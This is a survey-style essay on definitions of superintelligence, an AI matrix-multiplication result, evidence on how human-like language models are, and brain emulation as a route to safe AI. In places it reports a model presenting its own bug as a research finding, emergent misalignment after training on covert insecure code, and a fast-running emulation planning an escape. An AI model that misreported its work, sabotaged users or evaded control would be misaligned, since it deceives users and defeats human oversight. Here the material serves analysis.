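Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system that performs at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence, by their definition, would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. It would have to do this on virtually any task of human interest, perhaps ten times faster than the experts. At that speed, outperforming 20,000 experts would mean doing better than 200,000 person-years of work in one year.

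The imaginary experts have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could meet any standard by first building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. Fixing the technology also deals with the problem in the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis, where human ability depended on which tools people could use. Under this definition, a machine that equalled the best experts in every field would fall somewhere between AGI and superintelligence.

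Even a system that met this standard would face limits. Signals can't travel faster than light, and computing takes energy. A crop trial takes a growing season unless someone can simulate the crop accurately. Factories take time to build, and thinking can't recover information that nobody recorded. Some mathematical questions can't be solved by any general method, and others take too many steps to solve exactly, although a good approximation is often enough.

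We can't tell from these limits whether, for example, a superintelligence could cure ageing. Some supposed limits may also be wrong. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the problem's size. In 2026, AI systems produced algorithms that refute the hypothesis, and Zhou (2026) reached the same result by another route in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*.

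### Beyond decades of human work

The clearest example of AI outdoing a whole research field comes from matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the usual way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications, or eight for a pair of two-by-two matrices. In 1969, Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that eight was the minimum, then found a way to do it with seven (Quanta Magazine, 2021). The same method works on larger matrices if each is split into four blocks, so doubling n multiplies the work by seven instead of eight. This lowers the exponent of n from 3 to about 2.81.

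Mathematicians spent the next five decades looking for the lowest possible exponent. It can't be below 2, because the answer alone has n² entries. Many expected it to be exactly 2, according to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

| Method | Exponent | n to that power, for n = 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 3 | 1,000,000 trillion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | About 70,000 trillion |
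| Best result before OpenAI's | 2.3712 | About 170 trillion |
| OpenAI's AI, October 2026 | 2.25 | About 32 trillion |

Progress on lowering the upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent had almost stopped by 2026. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) gives the earlier record as 2.371339, and Zhou gives a later one of 2.371177. OpenAI's AI then lowered the bound to below 2.258 in September and to 9/4, or 2.25, in October. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4.

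The October method uses a shortcut for multiplying polynomials. Multiplying 1 + 2x by 3 + 4x in the usual way takes four multiplications of coefficients. But the answer has only three coefficients, so its values at three points determine it. At x = 0, 1 and −1, the values are 1 × 3 = 3, 3 × 7 = 21 and (−1) × (−1) = 1, and only 3 + 10x + 8x² fits all three. The proof breaks large polynomial multiplications into smaller ones until the pieces are simple matrix multiplications. At one stage, it fits three smaller problems into a long polynomial that has obvious room for two.

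The November proof shows that no method can do better. It assumes that a faster one exists and uses it to repeatedly shrink a kind of network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. Eventually the network becomes smaller than another theorem allows, so the faster method can't exist. OpenAI also had the exponent checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

People could follow the October proof once they had it. Within three weeks, Amanov and colleagues published their own version, extending the result from the complex numbers to every field, a broad class of number systems. In November, *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) simplified the proof further. The AI had also built on a theory Strassen developed in the 1980s, so in this case it surpassed human researchers while using ideas they could recognise.

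On this one problem, AI did what Genewein and colleagues would ask of a superintelligence on almost every problem. Mathematics suits AI especially well, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. The result won't speed up everyday computing, but it sets a limit that applies to any method, however intelligent the person or machine that designs it. According to Maier, the November proof shows that multiplying two n-by-n matrices always takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which is about 16 trillion for n = 1 million.

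## How human-like are today's AI systems?

The training of today's leading AI systems combines the aims of copying people and surpassing them. Developers first train a system to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to train it to get results by whatever method works. The finished system may therefore resemble people in some respects and not in others, so we have to consider its outputs, the processes that produce them, and its motives separately.

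### Animals and ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, thinks developers are building "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals. He reasons that evolution produced brains, whereas developers train models to imitate what people have put on the internet (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*).

In *The space of minds*, Karpathy compares the pressures that shaped each. Animals had to keep a body alive in a dangerous world, which gave them fear, anger and drives for status and reproduction. Social animals also had to keep track of friends and enemies. Three quite different pressures shape a language model:

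- **Human text.** Most of the training signal comes from imitating text, so the model starts out as a "shape shifter" that can continue almost any kind of document.
- **Task rewards.** Reinforcement learning favours guessing what kind of task this is and doing whatever earns the reward.
- **User approval.** Companies try out different versions on the public and keep the ones that bring people back, which favours flattery.

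Karpathy also uses these pressures to explain why models are good at some things and oddly bad at others. Evolution favours all-round competence because an animal that fails at any one of many tasks may die, whereas a model faces no such penalty for failing to count the letters in "strawberry".

This is an argument from causes, and different causes can have similar effects. Karpathy himself says the contrast is muddled, because models learn from things people made. A model never had to escape a predator, but it has processed many descriptions of frightened people. He also thinks developers could and should make models more animal-like over time.

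### Predicting what people choose

Centaur is the most direct attempt to make a language model behave like a person. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on text records of 160 psychology experiments. The records cover more than 60,000 people and 10 million choices. In one kind of experiment, a person chooses repeatedly between two slot machines without knowing which pays better. Centaur receives the instructions and the record of the game so far, then predicts the person's next choice.

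The researchers set aside a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice the person made, so a lower score is better. The last column converts each score back into a probability.

| Model | Score | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Psychologists' models, each built for one kind of experiment | 0.56 | 57% |
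| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments used to compare them. Llama came close to those models without special training, so ordinary text evidently contains a good deal of information about how people choose.

Centaur also predicted people's choices well in some experiments that were new to it. One was a version of a treasure-hunting game it had trained on, with magic carpets instead of spaceships. Another was a farming game with three options, although its training had included no games with exactly three.

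Predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like them. Musslick (2025) gives the example of a game in which the better option changes partway through. A rule that always repeats the last choice will predict most of a sensible player's choices, because the player switches only once. But if the same rule is used to play the game, it never switches. Binz and colleagues did let Centaur play by itself in three kinds of experiment. In one it scored 54.1 points on average, against 52.8 for people, and in another it reproduced the mixture of learning strategies that different people use. These results are encouraging but cover only a small part of the collection.

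In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested whether Centaur uses its task instructions. They chose the four tasks on which it predicted people best and replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur largely ignored the order and still predicted the original participants' choices better than the psychologists' models did on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding removed everything except the list of past choices, Centaur still beat those models on two of the four. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as how often people repeat a choice.

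The false instruction is a slightly unfair test of prediction, since the real participants never saw it and Centaur correctly predicted what they did. Centaur also did better with the proper instructions than without them, so it must have used them to some extent. But a model of a person should change its behaviour when its instructions change.

In other tests, Centaur behaved in ways no person could. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven, according to a news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025). O'Grady (2025) reports that critics also pointed to its superhuman reaction times. *Centaur: A model without a theory* attributes such results to Centaur's lack of the most basic limits on human thinking. This omission is serious on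 Griffiths's account of human intelligence, which traces many features of human thinking to such limits.

The most general criticism is that prediction isn't explanation. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of cognition, and so can't be a step towards a unified theory of the mind. A table of past tides can likewise predict next week's high water without any reference to the Moon. Binz and colleagues can reply that the extra training made Centaur's internal representations better at predicting brain activity, even though they had trained it only on choices. This suggests that the network holds some of the same information as the brain, but doesn't establish that it uses the information in the same steps.

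Centaur therefore shows that a language model's choices can be made to resemble people's across a wide range of experiments. By the earlier distinction, Centaur is a partial simulation of human participants, not an emulation.

### Jagged ability

Models seem less human when judged by what they get right and wrong. Researchers call their ability jagged because one system can be superhuman at some tasks and worse than most people at others. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" in November 2026.

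*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) is a collection of 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, which test the same skill with small changes in wording or layout. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times. They used the answers to calculate how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each.

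| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right on all 16 tries. Some drop is inevitable because small error rates add up. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were random, its single-try success rate of 97.8% would give it only about a 70% chance of 16 correct answers in a row. It did much better because it mostly failed the same few questions every time.

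Models from different companies also shared some blind spots. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, although they nearly always solved the other three.

These results don't show that people are more reliable. On the questions used to start each family, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models. Nobody answered the same question repeatedly, so we don't know how consistent people would have been. The exam also includes only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong and at least three out of four people got right, so it is a poor guide to how often models fail at everyday tasks.

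The test is better evidence of which kinds of question are hard for people and which are hard for models. People did worst on mathematics and language questions and best on questions about pictures, while the models did best on mathematics and worst on pictures. Across 19 narrower kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so the kinds people found easier tended to be harder for models. Of these, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

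Some of the model's mistakes were more like human ones. In 8% of its wrong answers, it gave the textbook solution to a well-known puzzle whose details had changed, or accepted a false assumption in the question. Similarly, when people were asked about a treaty connected with an event that never happened, three out of four named a real treaty.

Longer tasks reveal different gaps. Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average in the October 2026 round. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was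 testing.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models reached the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

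Epoch's test mainly measures level of ability, and a new employee might fail it as well. But it is odd that a model could program and run the experiment so well and still not suspect a problem when a fifth of the answers were missing, as we would expect a person with those skills to do. Skill at one mental task is a fair guide to skill at related ones in people, but a much worse guide in models, even when their individual answers read as if a person had written them.

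### How models reach their answers

An odd mistake can be a clue to the process behind it, as Marr and Poggio found with human vision. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted which mistakes language models would make from the way developers train them. Evolution left people with back pain and a love of fatty food because it shaped them for their ancestors' lives, and training to predict the next word should leave traces in a model too. The model should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has nothing to do with likelihood.

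In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in o1. OpenAI had trained this model by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. One task was to decode messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding only requires moving each letter back, so the content of the message shouldn't affect accuracy. But o1 decoded 92% of messages correctly when the answer was very probable text, and only 47% when it was very improbable.

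People also find it easier to spot a slip in a message that makes sense, so this alone doesn't prove that the process is inhuman. Comparing two versions of the cipher gives stronger evidence. Moving letters 13 places is common on the internet, where people use it to hide jokes and spoilers, while moving them 12 places is rare. Both are equally easy for a person with pencil and paper. McCoy and colleagues found that o1 did equally well on both when the hidden message was highly probable, but did worse on the rare version when it wasn't. It also used far more reasoning on the rare version. GPT-4's trouble with counting to 29 probably had a similar cause.

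o1 dates from 2024, and newer models are far more capable. But the wrong answers to altered riddles in Humanity's First Exam suggest that familiar text still pulls some of them off course.

Researchers can also examine a network's activity while it works. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that some models add numbers using a helix, a method no school teaches. Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* reports another. To add 36 and 59, Claude uses two paths at once. One estimates the size of the answer while the other works out the exact last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the standard method of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1.

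Claude's explanation is what a person would write, but it doesn't match what the network did. This is a problem for the method Newell and Simon used on their students, because someone who compared Claude's description with a schoolchild's would wrongly conclude that both had used the same procedure. People also give unreliable accounts of their own thinking, but a child who has learned to carry does use that procedure.

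Other processes look more human. Anthropic found that when Claude writes a rhyming couplet, it often picks the rhyming word before starting the second line, then writes towards it, as poets do. The researchers had expected no such planning, because the model produces one word at a time.

As language models have improved, they have become less human-like even at the basic skill of predicting text. Oh and Linzen (2026) say that the models now predict words far more accurately than people do, and attribute this to more training data and better memory. A better model may therefore be less useful to a psychologist who wants to know which words will surprise a human reader, because imitating what people write is different from imitating how they read.

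Overall, the evidence is against the idea that models generally work out answers as people do. The wording of an answer is a poor guide to how a model reached it, so any similarity has to be checked task by task, by experiment or by looking inside the network.

### Why assistants act like human characters

Chatbots often express frustration when a task goes badly and pleasure when it goes well. A Claude model running a vending-machine business even told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation for such behaviour.

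Modeling what the people in a novel or an online argument believe and want helps to predict the text. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic think language models therefore learn to simulate a huge range of characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. On this view, a user interacts with something like a character in a story, and the network is more like the story's author.

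The persona selection model makes sense of some otherwise puzzling experimental results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code without telling the user, it also began to talk about harming people and taking over the world. Faulty code does not imply a wish for power, but a person who secretly sabotages a customer's program is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training shifted the Assistant towards a malicious character. The same training examples did not have this effect when the user asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who plays a bully in a school play and learns to act rather than to bully.

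Evidence from inside the networks supports this view. One pattern of activity that controls this kind of misbehaviour in GPT-4o also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes similar patterns that control other character traits. Another pattern, which separates the Assistant from less assistant-like characters, already exists before the training that creates the Assistant. However, Marks and colleagues admit that patterns left over from the original text may be easier for researchers to find than new ones.

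Unhuman mistakes, such as saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, seem to count against the theory. Marks and colleagues reply that the network is still portraying a human-like character, but badly, as an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water would portray a chemist. This explanation is plausible when a model miscounts the letters in a word, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any strange behaviour could be blamed on poor portrayal. The theory is stronger when it predicts something in advance, such as how the effect of training on insecure code depends on whether the user asked for it.

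The theory leaves open whether the Assistant's motives are the only ones in the system. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program, and has no goals of its own. At the other, it is like an alien creature wearing the Assistant as a mask. In between, a simple mechanism might choose among personas. For example, if a company trained a model to keep users talking, the network might learn to switch to whichever character the user found most engaging, even though none of the characters had that goal.

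An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect text outside its own part of the conversation. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's unfinished message, in which the user was about to flip a coin. If it landed heads, Claude would solve a probability puzzle, and if tails, it would help to poison a city's water. Claude gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Before its assistant training, the same network usually gave both about the same probability. The researchers don't think this settles where the preference comes from.

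The motives that assistants express are therefore often recognisably human, or come from fictional robots. Their human origin doesn't make these motives safe, since human characters include liars and tyrants. We also don't know whether the same motives would guide a system that had more power.

### Does more reinforcement learning make models less human-like?

Reinforcement learning can produce skill without human examples, as it did when AlphaGo Zero learned Go from random play. Language models, however, have already learned from people before reinforcement learning begins, so how human-like they end up depends partly on how much that later training adds. The evidence on this is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar kinds of encryption, which suggests that later training mostly draws out existing abilities. But in another 2025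 study, small models that practised difficult chess puzzles seemed to gain new abilities.

More reasoning can make a model's outputs more human-like in some ways and less so in others. o1 was much better than earlier models at rare versions of common tasks, so in that respect it behaved more like a person following a rule. Humanity's First Exam suggests that more reasoning can also have the opposite effect. With little reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon was right on all 16 tries in 55% of the mathematical families and 67% of the visual ones. More reasoning raised these figures to 98% and 70%. The model had been better at the visual problems, as people are, but became much better at the mathematical ones. This comparison varies how long one model reasons, not how much training it has had, so it is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

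It is harder to say what happens to inner processes. Rewarding a network for correct answers does nothing to preserve human methods when others work better. One worry is that models will start to reason in a language that earns more reward but that people can't follow. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether their theory predicts this. The written reasoning should stay readable if the network treats it as the Assistant's thoughts, but is less likely to if the network treats it as scratch work for producing the answer.

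Karpathy expects models trained this way to seek whatever earns the reward. Marks and colleagues expect networks to keep reusing human-like characters as long as those characters fit what the training rewards, because adapting what already works is simpler than starting again. They say that developers greatly increased this kind of training in 2025, yet the persona selection model seems no less useful for predicting how assistants behave. This is the impression of people who support the theory, not a measurement. They also think the theory could weaken as training grows, especially if developers train models for work very unlike conversation, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor readings. People have written very little from that point of view, so a model would have few human characters to draw on.

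## Can a brain be copied, and would a brain-like AI be safe?

Language models pick up human traits from text, which contains very little information about the brains that produced it. The most literal way to make a human-like machine would be to copy a brain. An accurate enough copy should have the same abilities and values as the original, for the same reasons. (Cognitive Emulation, despite its name, is a proposal to copy human reasoning without copying brains.) Nobody is close to copying a human brain, but researchers have working models of some worm and fly behaviors.

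### How to copy a brain

Zanichelli and colleagues, who surveyed the field in 2025, describe a process with roughly five steps:

1. **Record the living brain.** Neurons signal with spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. Electrodes detect single spikes, but only from hundreds or a few thousand nearby neurons. Calcium imaging covers many more. Researchers genetically alter neurons to glow when active and film them through a microscope, but the glow is too slow to separate most spikes.
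2. **Map the wiring.** After the animal dies, technicians preserve its brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The resulting map, a connectome, lists which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses (the junctions between neurons).
3. **Fit a model.** Modellers turn the map into equations. They use the recordings to estimate what the map leaves out, such as how strongly each synapse acts.
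4. **Give it a body.** A robot or a simulated body supplies sensations and turns the model's output into movement, which changes what the model senses next.
5. **Test it.** Researchers compare the model with the animal in situations they didn't use for fitting. The best tests interfere with both, for example by silencing the same neuron in each and checking whether their behavior changes in the same way.

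A fruit fly model from 2024 shows how simple the third step can be. Philip Shiu, who also worked on the 2025 survey, built it with colleagues from a map of over 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each neuron in the model has a voltage that drifts back towards a resting level. Incoming spikes push the voltage up or down, and when it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. The size of the push that neuron *j* gives neuron *i* is

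w = W × s × n

Here n is the number of synapses from *j* to *i*, and s is +1 if *j* excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. Ten synapses from an exciting neuron raise the voltage by 10W, and four from an inhibiting neuron lower it by 4W. W is the same throughout the brain and was the only number the modellers had to fit. They chose it so that strong activity in the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would make a neuron that extends the mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

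This model agreed with 91% of 164 experimental results, which is impressive for a model with one fitted number. But the tests mainly covered feeding and grooming, which biologists already understood fairly well. The model also had no body, and its neurons fired only when something stimulated them.

Even a complete wiring map can mislead about how signals travel through a brain. In the worm *C. elegans*, researchers used light to activate neurons one at a time and measured the effects on others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring map, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. Modellers can adjust a model's settings until its activity matches the animal's, but many different settings can produce the same activity, so the model may still be a simulation rather than an emulation.

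### Progress from worms to people

The table gives the state of the field in Zanichelli and colleagues' survey.

| Animal | Neurons | Best recording | Wiring map | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | About half the neurons | Complete, for several worms | Crawls towards food in a simulated body |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | About 80% of the brain, roughly once a second | Imaged, with corrections under way | Single circuits, including one that steers a robot |
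| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Most of the brain, but rarely single cells | Complete | Whole brain, tested on feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 1 million neurons, twice a second | 0.2% of the brain | Pieces of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About 100 neurons from one probe | 0.00007% of the brain | Tests of whether computers can handle the size |

Nobody has recorded single spikes across the whole brain of any animal, even if 90% of the neurons counts as whole. The closest attempt used a fast indicator that responds to voltage to record between a quarter and a third of the neurons in one zebrafish, more than 200 times a second.

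Mammalian brains are much harder to record because they scatter light. In a mouse, microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 mm of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect anyone to record a whole mammalian brain in the foreseeable future. They propose instead to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its activity, then infer the activity of larger brains from their structure. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

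Mapping has improved faster. The original worm map took 15 years and cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, while recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron, largely because software now does most of the tracing. At that price, mapping a larval zebrafish brain would cost $10 million, a mouse brain $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. These figures are probably too low for mammals, whose neurons are larger and more complicated in shape. In the human sample, experts spent over three and a half hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, correcting a whole human brain would take about 150 million working years.

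The cost has already fallen about 165-fold, and newer AI methods make far fewer of the most troublesome tracing errors, so such calculations don't show that the job is impossible. The New York Times (2025) reported that charting a whole mouse brain would take decades or centuries with the methods available then.

### New results on flies and mice

In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. It is the largest brain map so far, with about 166,000 neurons. Modellers can now follow signals from the brain to the neurons that drive the legs and wings, which should make it much easier to connect a model to a body.

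In March 2026, a San Francisco company called Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon connected a model of over 125,000 neurons to a virtual body, which performed several behaviors. In its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company is more modest and calls the fly "still very much a work-in-progress".

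Two weeks after Eon's announcement, other researchers got a network based on a worm's connectome to control a virtual fly's body, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Worms have no legs, so their wiring can't contain instructions for walking on six legs. The researchers must have supplied that skill by training. This doesn't prove that Eon's fly works the same way, but it shows that a video of a virtual fly walking is weak evidence that a fly's wiring produces the walk. A better test would be to replace the fly's wiring with a worm's or a scrambled version, without retraining, and check whether the fly still walks.

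The new map also inspired hobbyists to post videos of virtual flies trading cryptocurrency and playing Beat Saber, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code was available and found that most didn't complete the loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had overtrained on one song and couldn't play others. In other projects, the interesting behavior came from a flexible program trained on top of the connectome. Mineault concludes that "we have not uploaded flies", though he likes the public interest.

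For mice, the main recent advance is larger simulations. In November 2025, a team used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse cortex with almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation*. Nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse cortex, so researchers have to infer most of the connections in a model this size from samples. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on both this simulation and the 2025 survey, says in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain* that the team is now moving on to the entire mouse brain. That would need about seven times as many neurons, but finding out how they connect is the harder problem.

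### Why people might be a good model for safe AI

If researchers learn to copy brains, or useful parts of them, the result might be easier to trust than an AI of unfamiliar design. Mineault and colleagues give three main reasons in their roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI safer.

People are robust, meaning they usually cope with situations they have never faced before. A driver who comes across a horse on a motorway will slow down, even if no driving lesson mentioned horses. People can also cooperate and understand what others mean. Someone asked to fetch coffee as fast as possible won't knock over people in the queue. Human-like intelligence is also familiar, because we have a lifetime's practice at guessing what other people want and noticing when they are lying.

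All three reasons hold for people in ordinary circumstances, but each has limits. The driver who copes with the horse may still fall for an obvious scam, and Mineault and colleagues admit that people's mental shortcuts leave them open to manipulation. Whether cooperation is good depends on its purpose, since armies rely on it too. Our skill at reading others relies on faces, voices and shared lives. It might fail with a brain emulation that had none of these, or that had spent much longer thinking about us than we had about it.

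### The roadmap's proposals

Mineault and colleagues evaluate eight ways to use neuroscience for AI safety. Most would copy only part of what a brain does, and each faces a different difficulty:

- **Copy the senses.** Researchers would build accurate models of sensory systems, work out why these are hard to fool, and use the same mechanisms in AI. This could prevent an AI from misreading a road sign, but not from having bad goals.
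- **Build embodied digital twins.** A network would learn to predict an animal's brain activity and behavior, then control a virtual body. This doesn't need a full wiring map, but the twin might behave correctly for the wrong reasons.
- **Build detailed biophysical models.** This is brain emulation, with all the difficulties of recording and mapping.
- **Improve cognitive architectures.** Researchers would scale up explicit models of human reasoning under uncertainty. People could inspect such a system more easily than a neural network, but earlier architectures such as Soar never grew into a general intelligence.
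- **Train AI on brain data.** Developers would adjust a network until it represented things more as human brains do. An AI could share our concepts, however, and still want something else.
- **Repeat evolution's curriculum.** An AI would go through challenges like those that shaped animals, in the hope of acquiring similar safeguards. The same challenges also produced predators and rivals.
- **Infer the brain's loss functions.** Developers would then train AI with them. But many different rewards can explain the same behavior, so researchers might infer the wrong ones.
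- **Study AI with the tools of neuroscience.** Methods for working out what neurons do can also help to explain artificial networks.

Studying AI with these tools seems the most likely proposal to work, because it doesn't require the AI to resemble a brain. It could help with existing language models even if no one ever emulates a mouse brain. The other proposals depend more on researchers finding the parts of the brain that make people safe and getting them to work in an AI.

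### A learning system and its drives

Steven Byrnes, who approaches AI safety through neuroscience, has a theory about which parts those are. He thinks most of the brain, including the cortex, is a learning system that starts with almost no knowledge of the world, gradually builds a model of it, and learns to plan. A much smaller steering system, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives such as hunger and fear. It rewards or punishes what the learning system does.

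A child tasting cake for the first time shows how the steering and learning systems might work together. The steering system detects sugar and sends a reward, which the learning system associates with what came before it. After a few cakes, the child is attracted to the sight of a bakery, and later to the idea of walking to one. The child now has a goal that involves bakeries, although the innate drive responds only to things like sugar.

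If this is roughly right, the same learning system could produce very different characters depending on its drives. Byrnes suggests working out which drives make people care about one another and building edited versions of those drives into an AI. Such an AI might deal with new moral questions much as a thoughtful person does, without its developers having to foresee them. If asked whether brain emulations deserve kindness, it could look for similar cases, read some philosophy and notice which thoughts aroused its sympathy.

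Nobody knows how the social drives work in enough detail to copy them. The tongue has receptors for sugar, but the body has no receptor for a friend's humiliation. A child has to learn what humiliation is, and each brain stores the idea somewhat differently, yet the steering system has to detect the idea and respond to it. An engineer who wanted to copy compassion would need to work out how the steering system does this or find a substitute.

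The right drives might also have the wrong effect without a human upbringing. Children learn whom to trust and how to share over many years of living with people roughly as weak as they are. An AI with the same drives could have a very different upbringing. Mineault and colleagues make the related point about copies that even identical twins can lead very different lives.

Kindness wouldn't prevent serious mistakes either. Suppose a well-meaning AI designs a fusion generator cheap enough to build in a garage. If neither the AI nor its users ask whether someone could turn the generator into a bomb, the AI's concern for people won't protect them. Human inventors can make the same mistake, and developers might reduce the risk by making the AI unusually cautious. But the more powerful the things an AI can invent, the better it must be at noticing their dangers, so human-level foresight may not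 be enough.

Copying the learning system without the social drives would be worse. Some people have normal intelligence but very little compassion or guilt, so intelligence doesn't seem to depend on these feelings. A company that understood how the cortex learns could build a system that learns the same way and give it whatever reward was most profitable. That system might plan like a person but have none of the feelings that stop most people from hurting others to get what they want.

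Developers may find this version easier to build, since the learning system is what makes an AI useful. The social drives are also hard to study, because the hypothalamus lies too deep in the brain for microscopes at the surface to see single cells. Many of its signals are chemical, and most current brain models omit chemical signalling or simplify it heavily. A model could therefore reproduce much of human problem-solving before it reproduced human restraint.

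### Are people a safe model?

Even a perfect copy would have human faults, including a tendency to favour its own group and go to war with others. Mineault and colleagues don't think we could avoid this by copying someone admirable, such as Gandhi. It's hard to agree on who is good enough, and a small copying error might change that person's character.

The plan to copy only chosen traits is sensible, but some good and bad traits may use the same abilities. Someone who understands what others believe and want can comfort or deceive them. Loyalty helps soldiers protect one another and also attack a village. If the same mechanisms produce both kinds of behavior, researchers can't keep one kind and delete the other without understanding how people come to use those mechanisms for good or ill.

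Choosing which human traits to copy also weakens the original reason for copying people, which is that we know a lot about how complete human beings behave. Some of that knowledge could apply to a faithful emulation. But nobody has observed a mind with human cooperation and no human aggression, so its designers would have to test it much as they would any other new AI. Designers could avoid some of this uncertainty by copying people more closely, but they would also keep more human faults.

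Humans' track record partly reflects their need for one another. Most people can't cheat everyone around them for long, because their victims can refuse to deal with them or take them to court. Even a dictator has to sleep, and relies on soldiers who may change sides. An emulation might not need other people, especially if it could run thousands of copies of itself. The good behavior of the person it was copied from would then be weaker evidence of how it would act.

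Much of the historical evidence about people with unusual power is discouraging. But people who badly want power are more likely to get it, so tyrants are not a random sample. Some rulers give up power, as George Washington did after two terms as president, and careful developers could look for someone with a similar temperament to copy. But whoever pays for the first emulation will have a say in the choice, and may prefer someone loyal or themselves.

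### A year in under nine hours

A copy could be as decent as its original and still be more dangerous, and the clearest example is a copy that runs faster. A perfect emulation of a trustworthy person, run at 1,000 times human speed, would live through a year in about 8.8 hours, roughly one working day for its human supervisor.

| Time for people | Time for the copy |
|---|---|
| One minute | Almost 17 hours |
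| One hour | About six weeks |
| A weekend, from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday | Over seven years |
| Four years between elections | 4,000 years |

A copy that runs much faster than a human brain can practice a new skill for 10,000 hours in a single day. If it decides on Friday evening to escape, it has what it experiences as over seven years to plan before anyone returns to the office on Monday. Courts and elections would hardly restrain it, because they work at human speed.

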